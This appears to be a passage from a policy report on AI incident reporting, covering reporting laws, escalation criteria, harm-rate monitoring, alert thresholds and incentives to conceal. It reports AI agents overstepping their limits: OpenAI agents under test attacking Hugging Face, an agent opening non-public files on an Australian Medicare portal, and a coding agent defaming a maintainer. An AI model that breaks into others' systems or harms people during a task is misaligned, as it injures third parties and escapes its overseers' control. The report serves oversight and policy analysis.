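| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, police or another suitable authority | In force |
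| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar to California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Applies from January 2027 |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Operators of networks in China | Serious cybersecurity incidents, whatever the cause | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Sector regulator and police, or the provincial cyberspace authority | In force |

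The Chinese deadlines are far shorter, but the more important difference is who has to report. China's measures require a report from the operator of the network under attack, who sees the damage but may not know what caused it. The American and European rules require one from the company that built the AI, which may not know that anything has happened even though it has the logs.

In the earlier example, an American company's agent gets into a Chinese power company's network. The power company would have an hour to report a serious intrusion, so Beijing could know about it the same day. The American developer would first have to discover what its agent had done. It would then have up to 15 days to tell California, if the event qualified for reporting, and California has no duty to tell Beijing. Beijing could therefore know about the intrusion for days or weeks while Washington had no information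 to share.

### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

Two cases show how long discovery can take. In the first, the victim was Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

- **11–13 July:** OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attack Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the attack.
- **20 July:** OpenAI identifies the attackers as its own agents.

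Nine days passed between the start of the attack on Hugging Face and its attribution. For the last four, the attack was public knowledge and OpenAI had the records that would identify the attacker.

A reporting deadline would have done little about this. The Code of Practice gave OpenAI five days from when it became aware of its model's involvement on 20 July, so a report on 25 July would have been on time. California's loss-of-control category would apply only if the attack had killed or injured someone. Even if lawyers could fit the agents' behaviour into the law's deception category, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it, until 4 August.

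Another part of the code could have helped, because signatories promise to look for incidents in outside sources, including media reports, social media posts and incident databases. If OpenAI had checked its agents' logs as soon as Hugging Face went public, it might have identified the attacker on 16 or 17 July. But the code doesn't say how quickly a company must check, and the Commission could not yet enforce the underlying duty in July. Only a reporting duty on the victim could have made the news come out before 16 July. China's four-hour rule would have done so if Hugging Face had been a Chinese operator and the attack serious enough, though Hugging Face could only have reported an unknown attacker.

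The second case took much longer. It involved a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

- **18 June:** An OpenAI agent opens non-public files on a Medicare portal.
- **August:** OpenAI learns of it.
- **10 September:** The Australian government receives word, 84 days after the event.

OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to discover the incident, depending on which day in August it did so, and the Australian government learned of it 10 to 40 days later. None of the deadlines in the table would have shortened the first delay, because a company can't report an incident before discovering it.

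Australia has its own reporting duties, but they fall on the victim, who must first notice the intrusion. An organisation covered by the Privacy Act must notify the people affected and the privacy regulator when a data breach is likely to cause serious harm, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre. Operators of critical infrastructure must report certain cyber incidents under another law, according to the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre. If the portal's operator had noticed the agent reading files in June, either duty might have applied, depending on what the files contained and whether the portal counted as critical infrastructure.

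The European deadline could have made a difference during the wait after August. If the intrusion counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, a report was due five days after OpenAI learned that its model was involved. That deadline fell 5 to 35 days before Canberra heard. If the intrusion counted only as a breach of people's rights, the limit was 15 days, and in the slowest case the report was due on 15 September, after Canberra already knew. In both cases the report would have gone to Brussels, and Australia would have received it only if someone in Europe passed it on. Neither the code nor SB 53 requires a developer to tell the government of the country where its agent did the damage, even when that government is a close American ally.

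Shorter deadlines are therefore a fairly weak remedy for cases like these. In the Medicare case, a duty to keep agents' logs and search them promptly could have saved several weeks, and a duty to notify the affected country could have saved most of the remaining delay. The notification duty is easier to write into law, but the logging duty is probably more useful, since a developer can't report what it doesn't know its agents did.

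### Reporting, sharing and responding

Deadlines are also only one part of how information about incidents moves. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that people often confuse three activities:

- **Information sharing** goes on all the time and in all directions. Companies, researchers and governments tell each other about threats and weaknesses before anything has gone wrong. It depends on trust.
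- **Incident reporting** starts with a specific event that meets a definition. Information usually flows one way, from a company to an authority, and often because the law requires it.
- **Incident response** is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, while it is still going on.

In the Hugging Face case, sharing would have meant warning other companies beforehand that agents under test might attack outside targets, and reporting would have meant telling the AI Office. Response meant stopping the agents and fixing whatever vulnerability they had used. A government can do well at one of these and badly at another. The forum warns that an office with a legal right to receive reports may not have staff who can act on them, for example when an incident happens at 6 p.m. on a Friday.

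The forum runs its own information-sharing scheme. In March 2025 its member companies signed an agreement covering weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal models, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. The forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but gives no examples that an outsider could check.

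The scheme began with six companies: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Hugging Face was not one of them, so a warning through this channel would not have reached the company that needed it in July. No Chinese developer takes part either. In May 2026 the forum was still exploring how to share information with governments.

### Mandatory or voluntary

The forum wants mandatory reporting to stay narrow. It argues that if the law defines incidents too broadly, officials will receive so many reports that they miss the serious ones, and companies will interpret vague wording in different ways. It prefers voluntary channels for near misses and early signs of trouble. It also worries that companies will share less if telling a colleague at another firm can trigger a legal duty to report. These points are reasonable, but the forum's members would have to do the reporting.

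*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a US government hub that would accept voluntary, confidential reports of incidents and hazards from companies, researchers and the public. The hub would be run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which works closely with companies and doesn't punish them. Companies that shared redacted versions of their reports would get better access to everyone else's. Employees who came forward would be protected from retaliation. The paper estimated the cost at $10–25 million a year, which is cheap by the standards of the AI industry.

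One of their models is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs so that pilots can voluntarily report mistakes to someone other than their regulator. It is a good precedent for reporting near misses but a poor argument against mandatory reporting, because American airlines must also notify federal investigators immediately after a crash.

The argument for mandatory reporting is that the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to report voluntarily. Some will stay quiet for fear of liability, and a company that reports honestly can look more dangerous than a rival that reports nothing. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University told a NIST workshop in May 2026 that existing records rely on second-hand accounts and lack information about the systems involved. She recommended a federal database with mandatory disclosure, alongside a confidential way to submit reports,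 according to NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*.

Experts agree more on the need for better ways to share incident reports than on making reporting compulsory. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and elsewhere to rank ways of improving AI security. Information and incident sharing came second for importance, behind a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The group was small, and some of the authors work for companies that sell AI security services, although independent reviewers checked the paper with that conflict of interest in mind.

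A combination of mandatory and voluntary reporting seems best. Events that hurt someone or break into someone else's systems are rare and clear enough for reports to be legally required, starting with a short form. Near misses are harder to define and much more numerous, so a confidential voluntary channel will probably collect more of them than a law would. Currently, though, voluntary reports barely reach governments. If an agent almost breaks out of a test in California, six companies may learn about it without any public authority finding out.

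### What the public databases contain

People outside companies and regulators depend mostly on two public collections of incident reports. The OECD's AI incidents monitor uses software to find news articles about AI incidents and hazards and group them into events. The AI Incident Database, maintained by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, lets anyone submit a published account, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database.

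Software can scan far more news than a few editors can, but it may mistake a speculative article for an event or split one event into two. Editors make fewer such mistakes but depend on what people submit. Both methods rely mostly on journalists having already reported the incident. Croxton and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the incident collections probably held only a small fraction of all incidents and were more useful for public accountability than for government analysis.

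The Medicare intrusion could not have appeared in either collection in June or July, because even OpenAI did not know about it. Standing conditions are also hard to capture, because news outlets seldom report them as events. Outsiders usually don't learn of a near miss inside a company unless an employee talks. Coverage of China is presumably thin too, because Chinese media work under censorship and English-speaking editors miss much of what they do publish.

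These gaps make trends hard to interpret. At the NIST workshop, Neil Thompson of MIT showed that entries in the AI Incident Database had risen rapidly and noted that most incidents of harm go unreported (Thompson, *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*). The rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI at the same rate of harm, or more reporters covering AI. Sean McGregor, the database's director, wrote in the summary of his talk at the same workshop that incidents in isolation offer little insight into how likely they are to recur. Estimating that likelihood would also require knowing how often people used similar systems without trouble, and companies hold those figures.

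The OECD has tried to make reports easier to compare. Its common reporting framework, published in 2025, lists 29 items a report could include, such as the date, the type of harm and the system involved, but makes only seven mandatory. The EU seeks to align its rules with both the framework and the OECD's incident monitor, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*. A shared format is modest progress, but it would let regulators in Brussels and Sydney recognize when they were looking at the same event. The United States or China could also adopt the format for its own records without having to trust the other.

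### Estimating the incidents that nobody listed

Comparing two incomplete lists of incidents can give a rough idea of how many both miss. Biologists use this method to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch more and see how many are marked. With incident databases, the incidents on the first list are the marked fish, and the second list is the new catch.

Suppose list A has 60 incidents, list B has 40, and 12 appear on both. Of the 40 incidents on list B, list A caught 12, or 30%. If list B is a fair sample of all incidents, list A has caught about 30% of everything. Its 60 entries are then 30% of the total, which must be about 200. As a formula:

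**estimated total = (entries on A × entries on B) ÷ entries on both = 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200**

The lists contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents between them, so about 112 are on neither.

The estimate of 200 is less precise than it looks, because chance has a large effect when there are only 12 shared entries. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 191, with a 95% range of roughly 117 to 265. If the databases describe the same events so differently that an analyst recognises only 8 of the 12 matches, the estimate rises from 200 to 300, which is a good practical reason to want the OECD's common format.

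The larger problem is that the formula assumes the lists are independent, so that an incident on list A is no more likely than any other to be on list B. Two databases that both rely on the news are far from independent. Suppose 400 incidents have happened and newspapers have covered 100 of them. List A includes 60 of those 100, and list B independently includes 40. On average 24 will appear on both, and the formula gives 60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100. That is the number of incidents the newspapers covered, and it leaves out the other 300. Serious incidents are also likely to appear on both lists, even without a shared source, because they are widely noticed. In both cases the overlap is larger than it would be if the lists were independent, so the estimate is too low.

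Lists can also overlap too little. Suppose 100 incidents happen in the United States and 100 in China. List A holds 60 of the American ones and no Chinese ones. List B holds 35 Chinese ones and 5 American ones, 3 of which are also on list A. The formula gives 60 × 40 ÷ 3 = 800, four times the true total. An analyst who treats the countries separately gets the American figure right, since 60 × 5 ÷ 3 = 100, but cannot estimate the Chinese one, because only list B has any Chinese entries. That would take a second source that covers China, which the Chinese government would probably have to provide or at least tolerate.

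For the two existing databases, dependence on the news is probably the stronger effect, so any estimate from them should be treated as a minimum. It would be better to compare either database with confidential reports to a regulator, because some of those reports never reach the press. The reports still wouldn't be fully independent, since companies are supposed to look for incidents in media reports and databases under the Code of Practice. With a third list, analysts could check whether some pairs of lists overlap more than chance would explain, and adjust for it. Regulators could make this possible without publishing anything confidential. The AI Office would only have to say how many reports it had received and how many of them matched an entry in each public database.

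## Deciding which signals become alerts

An authority that receives incident reports and test results must decide which of them other governments need to hear about. Recipients will stop reading if officials pass on everything, but waiting for certainty may delay a warning until it is no longer useful. Health and financial regulators have written rules for this decision, and researchers have recently drafted some for AI. The United States and China have not published a threshold for their new incident channel, so the choice of rule is still open.

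### Rules from health and banking

The annexes in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) divide disease events into three groups. Countries must always notify WHO of smallpox, polio from wild virus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. A single case is enough, whatever the context, according to WHO's *IHR Brief 2*. For diseases such as cholera, pneumonic plague and Ebola, officials must work through four questions. They do the same for any other event that might matter internationally, even if nobody knows its cause:

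1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A country must notify WHO if it answers "yes" to at least two of the four questions. A cluster of unexplained pneumonia near a busy airport would probably count as both unusual and likely to spread, even before anyone had identified the germ or knew how many people had died. Of the 16 possible combinations of answers, 11 lead to notification, so the rule favours notification.

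Countries should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. The British government's protocol, *International Health Regulations 2005*, then gives officials 24 hours to notify WHO and requires sign-off from the health ministry.

European financial regulators rely more on numbers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), banks and other financial firms must report "major" computer incidents. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines these as incidents that affect a critical service and pass at least two further thresholds:

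- The incident affects more than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 of them. (Similar percentages apply to transactions and business partners.)
- It lasts more than 24 hours, or an important system is down for more than 2.
- It has an impact in two or more EU countries.
- It costs the firm more than €100,000.
- It damages data in a way that harms the business.
- It harms the firm's reputation, for which media coverage is enough.

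A bank whose payment app fails for three hours and locks out 12% of customers has to report the incident. A malicious break-in that could lead to data loss counts as major without meeting a second threshold. Firms may also report threats that have not yet done any harm but are likely to materialise and could affect critical services, many clients or several countries.

Both rules have a few automatic triggers and a "two of several" test for everything else. The DORA test is easier to apply consistently, because a bank knows how many clients it has. The health test works better for something new, because officials can call an event unusual before they have counted anything, and in the first hours of an AI incident they will often have little to count.

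### Eight criteria for AI incidents

The most detailed proposal for AI comes from Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. They drew on the health and banking rules, among others, and cut 27 candidate criteria to eight. Each assessment ends in one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means mobilising governments for a joint response, "alert" means passing on information or offering support, and "discard" means that no international action follows. Assessors take the criteria in order:

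1. Was AI a cause? Assessors also record how confident they are. If they are unsure, they keep the case open and look for more evidence.
2. Is the system in scope? Some laws exempt military uses, but the written criteria exempt nothing.
3. Has one of three emergencies occurred? These are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of a dangerous model's weights, with no confirmation that anyone has contained it; and a developer that cannot confirm it is able to correct or shut down its system. Any of them means immediate escalation, without proof of harm.
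4. Is the incident part of a pattern? Assessors look for related incidents within about 30 days if they share technology, such as the same model or dataset. The window is 60 days for similar uses or users and 90 days for similar behaviour in different models. Assessors then score the group as one incident.
5. How severe is the harm? They identify the type, such as injury or financial loss, and score it from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A score of 4 or 5 in any one type means escalation.
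6. Is the harm crossing borders? Confirmed harm in two or more countries means escalation. So does harm still spreading across a border, if it is irreversible or if stopping it requires action abroad. Other harm that is spreading across borders leads to an alert.
7. Does permanent damage in one country have consequences for others? If it does, the case escalates even when the incident itself has stopped.
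8. Was it a serious near miss? Officials send an alert if the event would have scored 4 or 5 and the same failure could affect other developers or countries. Otherwise they discard it.

For the seventh criterion, assessors consider separately whether someone can halt the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore its technical state and repair the effects on society. At each stage they estimate the share of the damage that is permanent, from 0 to 1. Few of these shares are clear on the first day, so assessors start with the worst plausible value and revise it later. The reasoning, which comes from environmental economics, is that a government can stand down if it was too pessimistic but may lose its chance to act if it mistakes permanent damage for temporary damage.

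The criteria omit intent because officials can rarely establish it early on. That is sensible, since an AI accident can look like an attack.

A single "yes" on any of the fifth to seventh criteria is enough to escalate, whereas the health questions require two. This makes the framework more sensitive and presumably more prone to false alarms.

The criteria could still exclude a case in which one country's AI entered another government's system. The Medicare intrusion harmed only Australia, and nothing was spreading, so it could be discarded unless the files that OpenAI's agent opened were very sensitive or the company could not confirm control of the agent. DORA has a better test, under which an incident concerns the authorities of another member state if its root cause came from that state or if it had a significant impact there. A similar rule for AI would make the Medicare intrusion a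 matter for both the US and Australian governments.

### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented incidents and to variations on them.

- **Escalated (5):** cyber-espionage with Anthropic's Claude Code; mass production of sexualised images with xAI's Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence; and the planting of Russian disinformation for AI companies to collect as training data.
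- **Alerts (2):** an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; and a coding agent that publicly defamed a software maintainer who had rejected its work.
- **Discarded (3):** an alleged ricin plot in India; AI targeting systems reportedly used by the Israeli military; and a school shooting in Canada by someone whose violent chats OpenAI had flagged but allegedly not passed to the authorities.

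In the cyber-espionage case, a group linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code to speed up intrusions into critical infrastructure in several countries. AI's role was clear because Anthropic had detected and disrupted the campaign. Harm in several countries is enough for escalation, even if the assessors disagree about its severity. But the framework doesn't settle which governments should receive the details, and here one obvious recipient, China, was also the suspected sponsor. Three of the five escalated cases were campaigns attributed to Chinese or Russian state actors. A channel between rivals is better suited to accidents and third-party attacks than to campaigns that one of the rivals is suspected of sponsoring.

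The Moltbook case led to an alert. Security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which let software act on a user's behalf. They could also control agents that had permission to spend money. They disclosed the flaw responsibly and it was closed within hours, so the actual harm scored only 2 or 3. The case still met the near-miss criterion because criminals could have caused harm scoring 4 or 5, and other agent platforms might have had the same weakness.

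Assessors discarded the ricin case. Indian authorities had broken up the alleged plot, and nobody had confirmed that the accused, a doctor who already knew some toxicology, had used AI. The assessors would have escalated the case immediately if a chatbot had given him expert-level help. Arguably they discarded it too early, because under their first criterion, a case should stay open while AI's role is uncertain.

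They also departed from their written criteria by exempting the military case, which they estimated would otherwise have been the most severe of the ten. They suggest adding a way to refer such cases to defence officials.

The result is encouraging for a first trial, but it is weak evidence that the framework works. The same researchers wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the outcomes. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently, and they call for exercises with outside participants. They picked the incidents to cover different risks and awkward cases, so "five out of ten" is not an estimate of how often real incidents would escalate. The two Russian cases also overlap, since both include the same entry in the AI Incident Database. All ten incidents had already been judged important enough to document, so the trial did not test how the criteria would handle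 thousands of mostly harmless signals.

### Four faults in rules for AI incidents

The exercise was more useful for exposing faults, some in existing laws and some in the framework itself.

Many laws make officials wait for confirmed harm. California's SB 53, for instance, covers the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury, which the developer may never learn of. Gomez and colleagues would drop the requirement for confirmed harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its effects. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend mapping who can observe each stage of an incident, so that the duty to warn falls on someone who has the evidence.

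The early triggers would still miss some cases, such as the Canadian shooting. Gomez and colleagues cite it as a case in which OpenAI closed an account over violent activity but did not alert police, because the activity did not meet its internal threshold for imminent risk. Their framework excludes the case because the AI detected a danger rather than causing one. That is probably right for an international alert, but a national system would need another way to handle such cases.

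Judging incidents one at a time hides harm that builds up. At the peak of the Grok case, users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people shown, some of whom were minors. In one passage of the paper, a single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, while the whole set would score 4 or 5. In another, the case never reaches 4 and escalates only because the harm crossed borders. If the same case can be scored two ways in the paper that sets out the framework, officials in Washington and Beijing could easily disagree about it.

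The time windows for finding patterns also look short, since OpenAI took more than six weeks to discover the Medicare intrusion. With a delay that long, assessors who count back 30 days from the day they learn of an incident would miss a related one that happened in the same week as the first. DORA's window is six months, and firms must check every month whether two or more smaller incidents within it share an apparent root cause and would together count as major.

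Some legal thresholds are almost impossible to measure quickly. Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident can be an infringement of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". To identify one, an engineer would have to know which obligations apply, what breaches each of them, and how a breach would appear in the data. Gomez and colleagues want regulators to agree beforehand on measurable substitutes, such as a number of people wrongly refused a benefit. However, a case just below a numerical threshold may matter as much as one just above it. The "two of several" rule reduces this problem a little, because an incident that narrowly misses one threshold can still pass two others.

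The last fault is to treat continuing harm with no clear start as an event. A chatbot used around the world will always meet the cross-border criterion if it contributes to psychological harm anywhere. Either the case stays escalated forever and officials learn to ignore it, or they accept the harm as normal and don't notice when it gets worse.

### Watching the rate of harm

The proposed remedy is to measure the usual rate of harm and warn when it changes, much as financial regulators already watch fraud losses. For AI, Gomez and colleagues suggest alerts for sudden spikes, sustained increases, or a rate that crosses a fixed limit. Companies now publish only occasional snapshots of harm. They would first have to agree on categories of harm and then measure them continuously.

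A small example shows where this could go wrong. Suppose a chatbot has 700 million weekly users, and 0.07% of them, or 490,000 people, show signs of serious distress. The rate is OpenAI's published estimate, and the rest is invented. Suppose also that officials send an alert whenever the rate rises by more than 10% in a month.

| What happens | New measured rate | People counted | Does the alert go out? |
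|---|---|---|---|
| A new version of the chatbot makes distress more common within a month | 0.09% | 630,000 | Yes, correctly |
| The rate rises by 2% a month for two years | 0.113% | About 790,000 | No |
| The number of users doubles over a year at the same rate | 0.07% | 980,000 | No |
| Better software finds 20% more of the distress that was already there | 0.084% | 588,000 | Yes, wrongly |

With so many users, random variation is a minor problem, but slow change and changes in measurement cause more trouble. Officials could catch a slow rise by comparing the rate with a fixed starting point as well as with the previous month. They could also track the number of people as well as the rate, and companies could run new detection software on old data before comparing it with new data. With these changes, the remedy seems workable for the largest companies.

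An alert triggered by a rise in harm doesn't show what level of harm was acceptable at the start. If nobody else sets the baseline, each company in effect sets its own, and a company that starts with a high level of harm can report that nothing has changed. A rise also doesn't show that a chatbot caused it. The alert should therefore prompt an investigation, and perhaps a request for other countries' figures, before anyone assigns blame.

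### When an alert is worth its cost

None of these criteria directly answers how sure officials need to be. Weather forecasters use a simple rule for that. Let C be the cost of an alert, including staff time, disruption and any secrets it gives away. Let L be the loss that the alert would avert if the danger is real, and p the probability that it is real. On average the alert averts p × L, so it is worth sending when p × L is greater than C. Dividing by L gives:

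**alert when p > C ÷ L**

L is only the part of the damage that a warning can prevent. If the recipient could patch half the vulnerable computers in time, L is half the total damage. If the warning comes after the attack, L may be close to zero. L also has to include losses in the other country, because a government that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too high.

Estimating p is harder than it looks, because real dangers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that officials receive 10,000 signals in a year and 10 of them point to real dangers. Their detector catches 90% of the real dangers and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless signals.

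| | Real dangers | Harmless signals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals received | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Signals that set off the detector | 9 | About 100 | About 109 |

Only 9 of the 109 alarms, about 8%, are real. The detector is quite accurate, but it screens so many harmless signals that false alarms far outnumber real ones.

Suppose an alert about a real danger averts a loss of 50, in whatever unit officials use. A technical notice from one government's experts to another's causes a loss of 1, so they should send it when p, the probability that the danger is real, is above 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. At 8%, about 9 of every 109 signals are real, and sending a notice for each is clearly worthwhile because it causes a loss of 109 and averts 9 × 50 = 450. A call between the two leaders causes a loss of 20, because it takes up their time and may cause alarm or leak to the press, so p must be above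 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. Making 109 calls would cause a loss of 2,180 to avert the same 450.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If only one signal in 10,000 is real, fewer than 1% of alarms are true, and even the technical notice isn't worth sending. If the detector's false-alarm rate is 0.1% instead of 1%, almost half the alarms are true and the leaders' call becomes worthwhile. Nobody has good figures for either rate in AI, so a government should adjust its thresholds as it learns whether its first alerts were right.

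### Why alerts need tiers

If the only choices in this example were silence and a call between leaders, officials would stay silent and fail to warn of all nine real dangers they had detected. A cheaper form of alert lets them act on weak evidence. Adding a middle tier and a more dangerous type of incident gives these illustrative thresholds:

| Tier | Cost of the alert | Threshold if it averts a loss of 50 | Threshold if it averts a loss of 1,000 |
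|---|---|---|---|
| Technical notice between experts | 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| Formal alert between ministries | 5 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Call between leaders | 20 | 40% | 2% |

The right-hand column shows why health officials report smallpox without working through any questions. When the possible loss is enormous, even a small chance of it justifies an alert. The same argument supports the three emergency triggers for AI, provided that officials define them narrowly. If officials routinely assume the worst, every incident will fall in the right-hand column and leaders will receive constant alerts.

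A technical notice can also improve the evidence. In the earlier example of an American company's agent inside a Chinese power company's network, each side has evidence that the other lacks. Suppose Chinese replies would confirm 90% of real dangers and wrongly confirm 10% of false ones. Of the 109 notices, they would confirm about 8 real dangers and 10 false ones. The probability that a confirmed danger is real would then be about 45%, up from 8% before the reply, which is enough for a call between leaders.

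Asking a rival for confirmation works only if the two sides have separate evidence. If both rely on the same faulty log, their agreement adds almost nothing. The rival might also refuse to answer, or lie, in which case the probability stays near 8% and the alert level should not change. Even then, the sender has lost little by asking. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, recommends a similar order when an incident may have a foreign connection, with governments exchanging limited evidence through a technical channel set up beforehand before anyone publicly assigns blame.

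Health officials already work in tiers. British officials may contact WHO informally about events that don't require notification. The next tier is formal notification, after which WHO can declare an international emergency. Amendments to the International Health Regulations, which took effect for most countries in September 2025, added a higher tier, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies.

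The lowest tier will produce many false alarms, 11 out of every 12 technical notices in the example, and the two governments would have to accept this before the first notice arrives. They could state a rough probability in each notice and tell the other side promptly when a signal turns out to be harmless. If a false notice leads to accusations or penalties, C goes up for the next one, and a signal with an 8% chance of being real may no longer be worth sending.

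## Why governments and companies withhold warnings

Officials or executives who are sure of a danger may still not report it, because a warning can hurt whoever sends it, while the incident itself often harms other people. An AI company that reports an incident can lose customers and give victims' lawyers a starting point for a lawsuit. It may also reveal what its models can do. For example, explaining how an agent broke into a power company shows how capable the agent is. The company's own government or a foreign one may then restrict its products. Governments face similar risks when they report incidents, but with embarrassment and trade barriers rather than lawsuits.

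### South Africa and the Omicron variant

South Africa notified WHO of the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus on 24 November 2021. The warning was fast, since the earliest South African sample known to contain the variant dates from 8 November, according to *Genetic diversity and spread dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 variants present in African populations*. Britain was the first to ban flights from the region, and the United States restricted entry on 26 November.

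The bans came too late to keep the variant out. *Critical national response in coping with Omicron variant* reports that America's first identified Omicron patient had returned to California from South Africa on 22 November, two days before South Africa notified WHO. Omicron was already the dominant strain in Britain when the country lifted its ban on 15 December, according to *Omicron*, an article on the lessons of the discovery. The bans may have slowed the spread a little by reducing infected arrivals.

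*The End of the Beginning*, an article on pandemic research, describes severe social and economic losses in southern Africa from the bans, especially in tourism. Patients in the region were often the last to get vaccines updated against the variant, even though those vaccines relied on early data that local scientists had shared. Critics of the bans worried that the next country to find a dangerous variant would not report it.

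Governments had reason to fear the consequences of reporting disease outbreaks. *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* (2000) notes that countries justified their failure to report by pointing to the harm other countries had suffered after reporting. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* (Lencucha and Bandara, 2021) gives examples of the damage outbreaks can do. Mexico's exports of fresh and chilled pork to Japan fell by over 60% after the 2009 swine flu outbreak. Kenya was far from the Ebola outbreak but still lost visitors who feared the disease. A government may therefore also come under pressure from its neighbours to play down bad news.

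AI companies could suffer in the same way from each other's incidents. Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database argues that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Bloomberg Government, 2025).

### When silence pays

A simple model shows when a government or company gains by staying silent. Reporting an incident costs R and brings help worth H, so the reporter loses R − H. If it conceals the incident, others discover it with probability d. It then suffers the same cost R plus a penalty P for the cover-up, so concealment costs d × (R + P) on average. Reporting is the cheaper choice when R − H is less than d × (R + P), which rearranges to:

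**report when H + d × P > (1 − d) × R**

The left side is the help received plus the penalty avoided. The right side is the cost that a successful cover-up would have saved.

Suppose R is 10, H is 2 and P is 5, in whatever unit the decision-maker uses. Reporting then costs 8 and concealment costs 15 × d. The two are equal when d is 8 ÷ 15, or about 0.53, so concealment pays unless the chance of discovery is above 53%. Other assumptions move that threshold:

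| Change from the starting case | Reporting pays when the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| No help for those who report | 67% |
| The penalty doubles, from 5 to 10 | 40% |
| Help rises from 2 to 5 | 33% |
| R halves for everyone, including those caught concealing | 30% |
| R halves, but only for those who report | 20% |

Penalties can't make up for poor detection. If the chance of discovery is only 10%, the penalty P has to exceed 70, or seven times the cost of reporting, before reporting is the better choice. A government is unlikely to impose a penalty that large on its own leading AI company, and nobody can impose one on the United States or China. Better detection works on both companies and great powers. If outsiders raise the chance of discovery from 10% to 60%, reporting is the better choice even with the original penalty of 5.

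The model leaves out a lot, including officials who report because they want to protect people, even if doing so harms their country, and officials who delay without any plan to deceive. Lencucha and Bandara recount that during the 2003 SARS epidemic, a report marked "top secret" reportedly went unopened for three days because nobody authorized to open it was available.

The model also assumes that the decision-maker knows about the incident, but a company that fears what it would have to report can avoid looking for incidents. Higher penalties for concealment may encourage this if they apply only to companies that knew. This is another reason to require developers to keep and search their agents' logs.

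### Testing the model on disease reports

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) tests the model using African countries' reports of meningitis to WHO. The incentives to report changed twice. In 1988, after an outbreak linked to the Hajj, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated. Many travellers could not afford the vaccine, and Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on those from countries with meningitis, which gave countries a reason not to report cases. In 1996, after another large outbreak, WHO helped set up a scheme that gave subsidised vaccine to countries whose reported cases crossed an epidemic threshold, so countries had more reason to report.

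The data covered 54 countries and showed how many reported any cases each year. Compared with the earlier trend, about 5% more of the countries stopped reporting each year after the Saudi rule, and about 6% more started each year under the vaccine scheme.

The fall came mostly from countries outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a long history of outbreaks. A sudden report of no cases from a country in the belt would not have been believable, so those countries had less to gain from silence. The model predicts this when discovery is likely.

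The evidence that help encourages reporting is stronger than the evidence that costs discourage it. Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles reports to adjust for changes in countries' general willingness to report disease. After this adjustment, the fall after 1988 shrank to 3.4% a year and was only weakly significant, while the rise after 1996 held up at 6.6%. WHO also standardised meningitis reporting when the vaccine scheme began, which may explain part of the rise. The researchers caution that a study of this kind can't prove cause and effect.

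*Concealing Disease*, an analysis of how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, found evidence that unwillingness to report contributes to delays. Most policy, however, focuses on improving countries' ability to detect outbreaks.

Information from outside official channels can overcome some of this unwillingness. According to the Transparency Policy Project, phone and internet messages from Guangdong and reports on ProMED-mail, a private disease-reporting service, led WHO to question the Chinese government about SARS in early 2003. The government then acknowledged the outbreak. WHO's revised rules let it act on such unofficial reports, which have prompted most of its recent outbreak investigations, as *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance* notes. The same article warns that a false rumour can lead to unwarranted sanctions against a country.

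### Detection without the source's consent

On 28 April 1986, radiation alarms went off as staff passed the gate monitors at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power plant. The plant's managers at first assumed their own plant was leaking and evacuated everyone they could spare.

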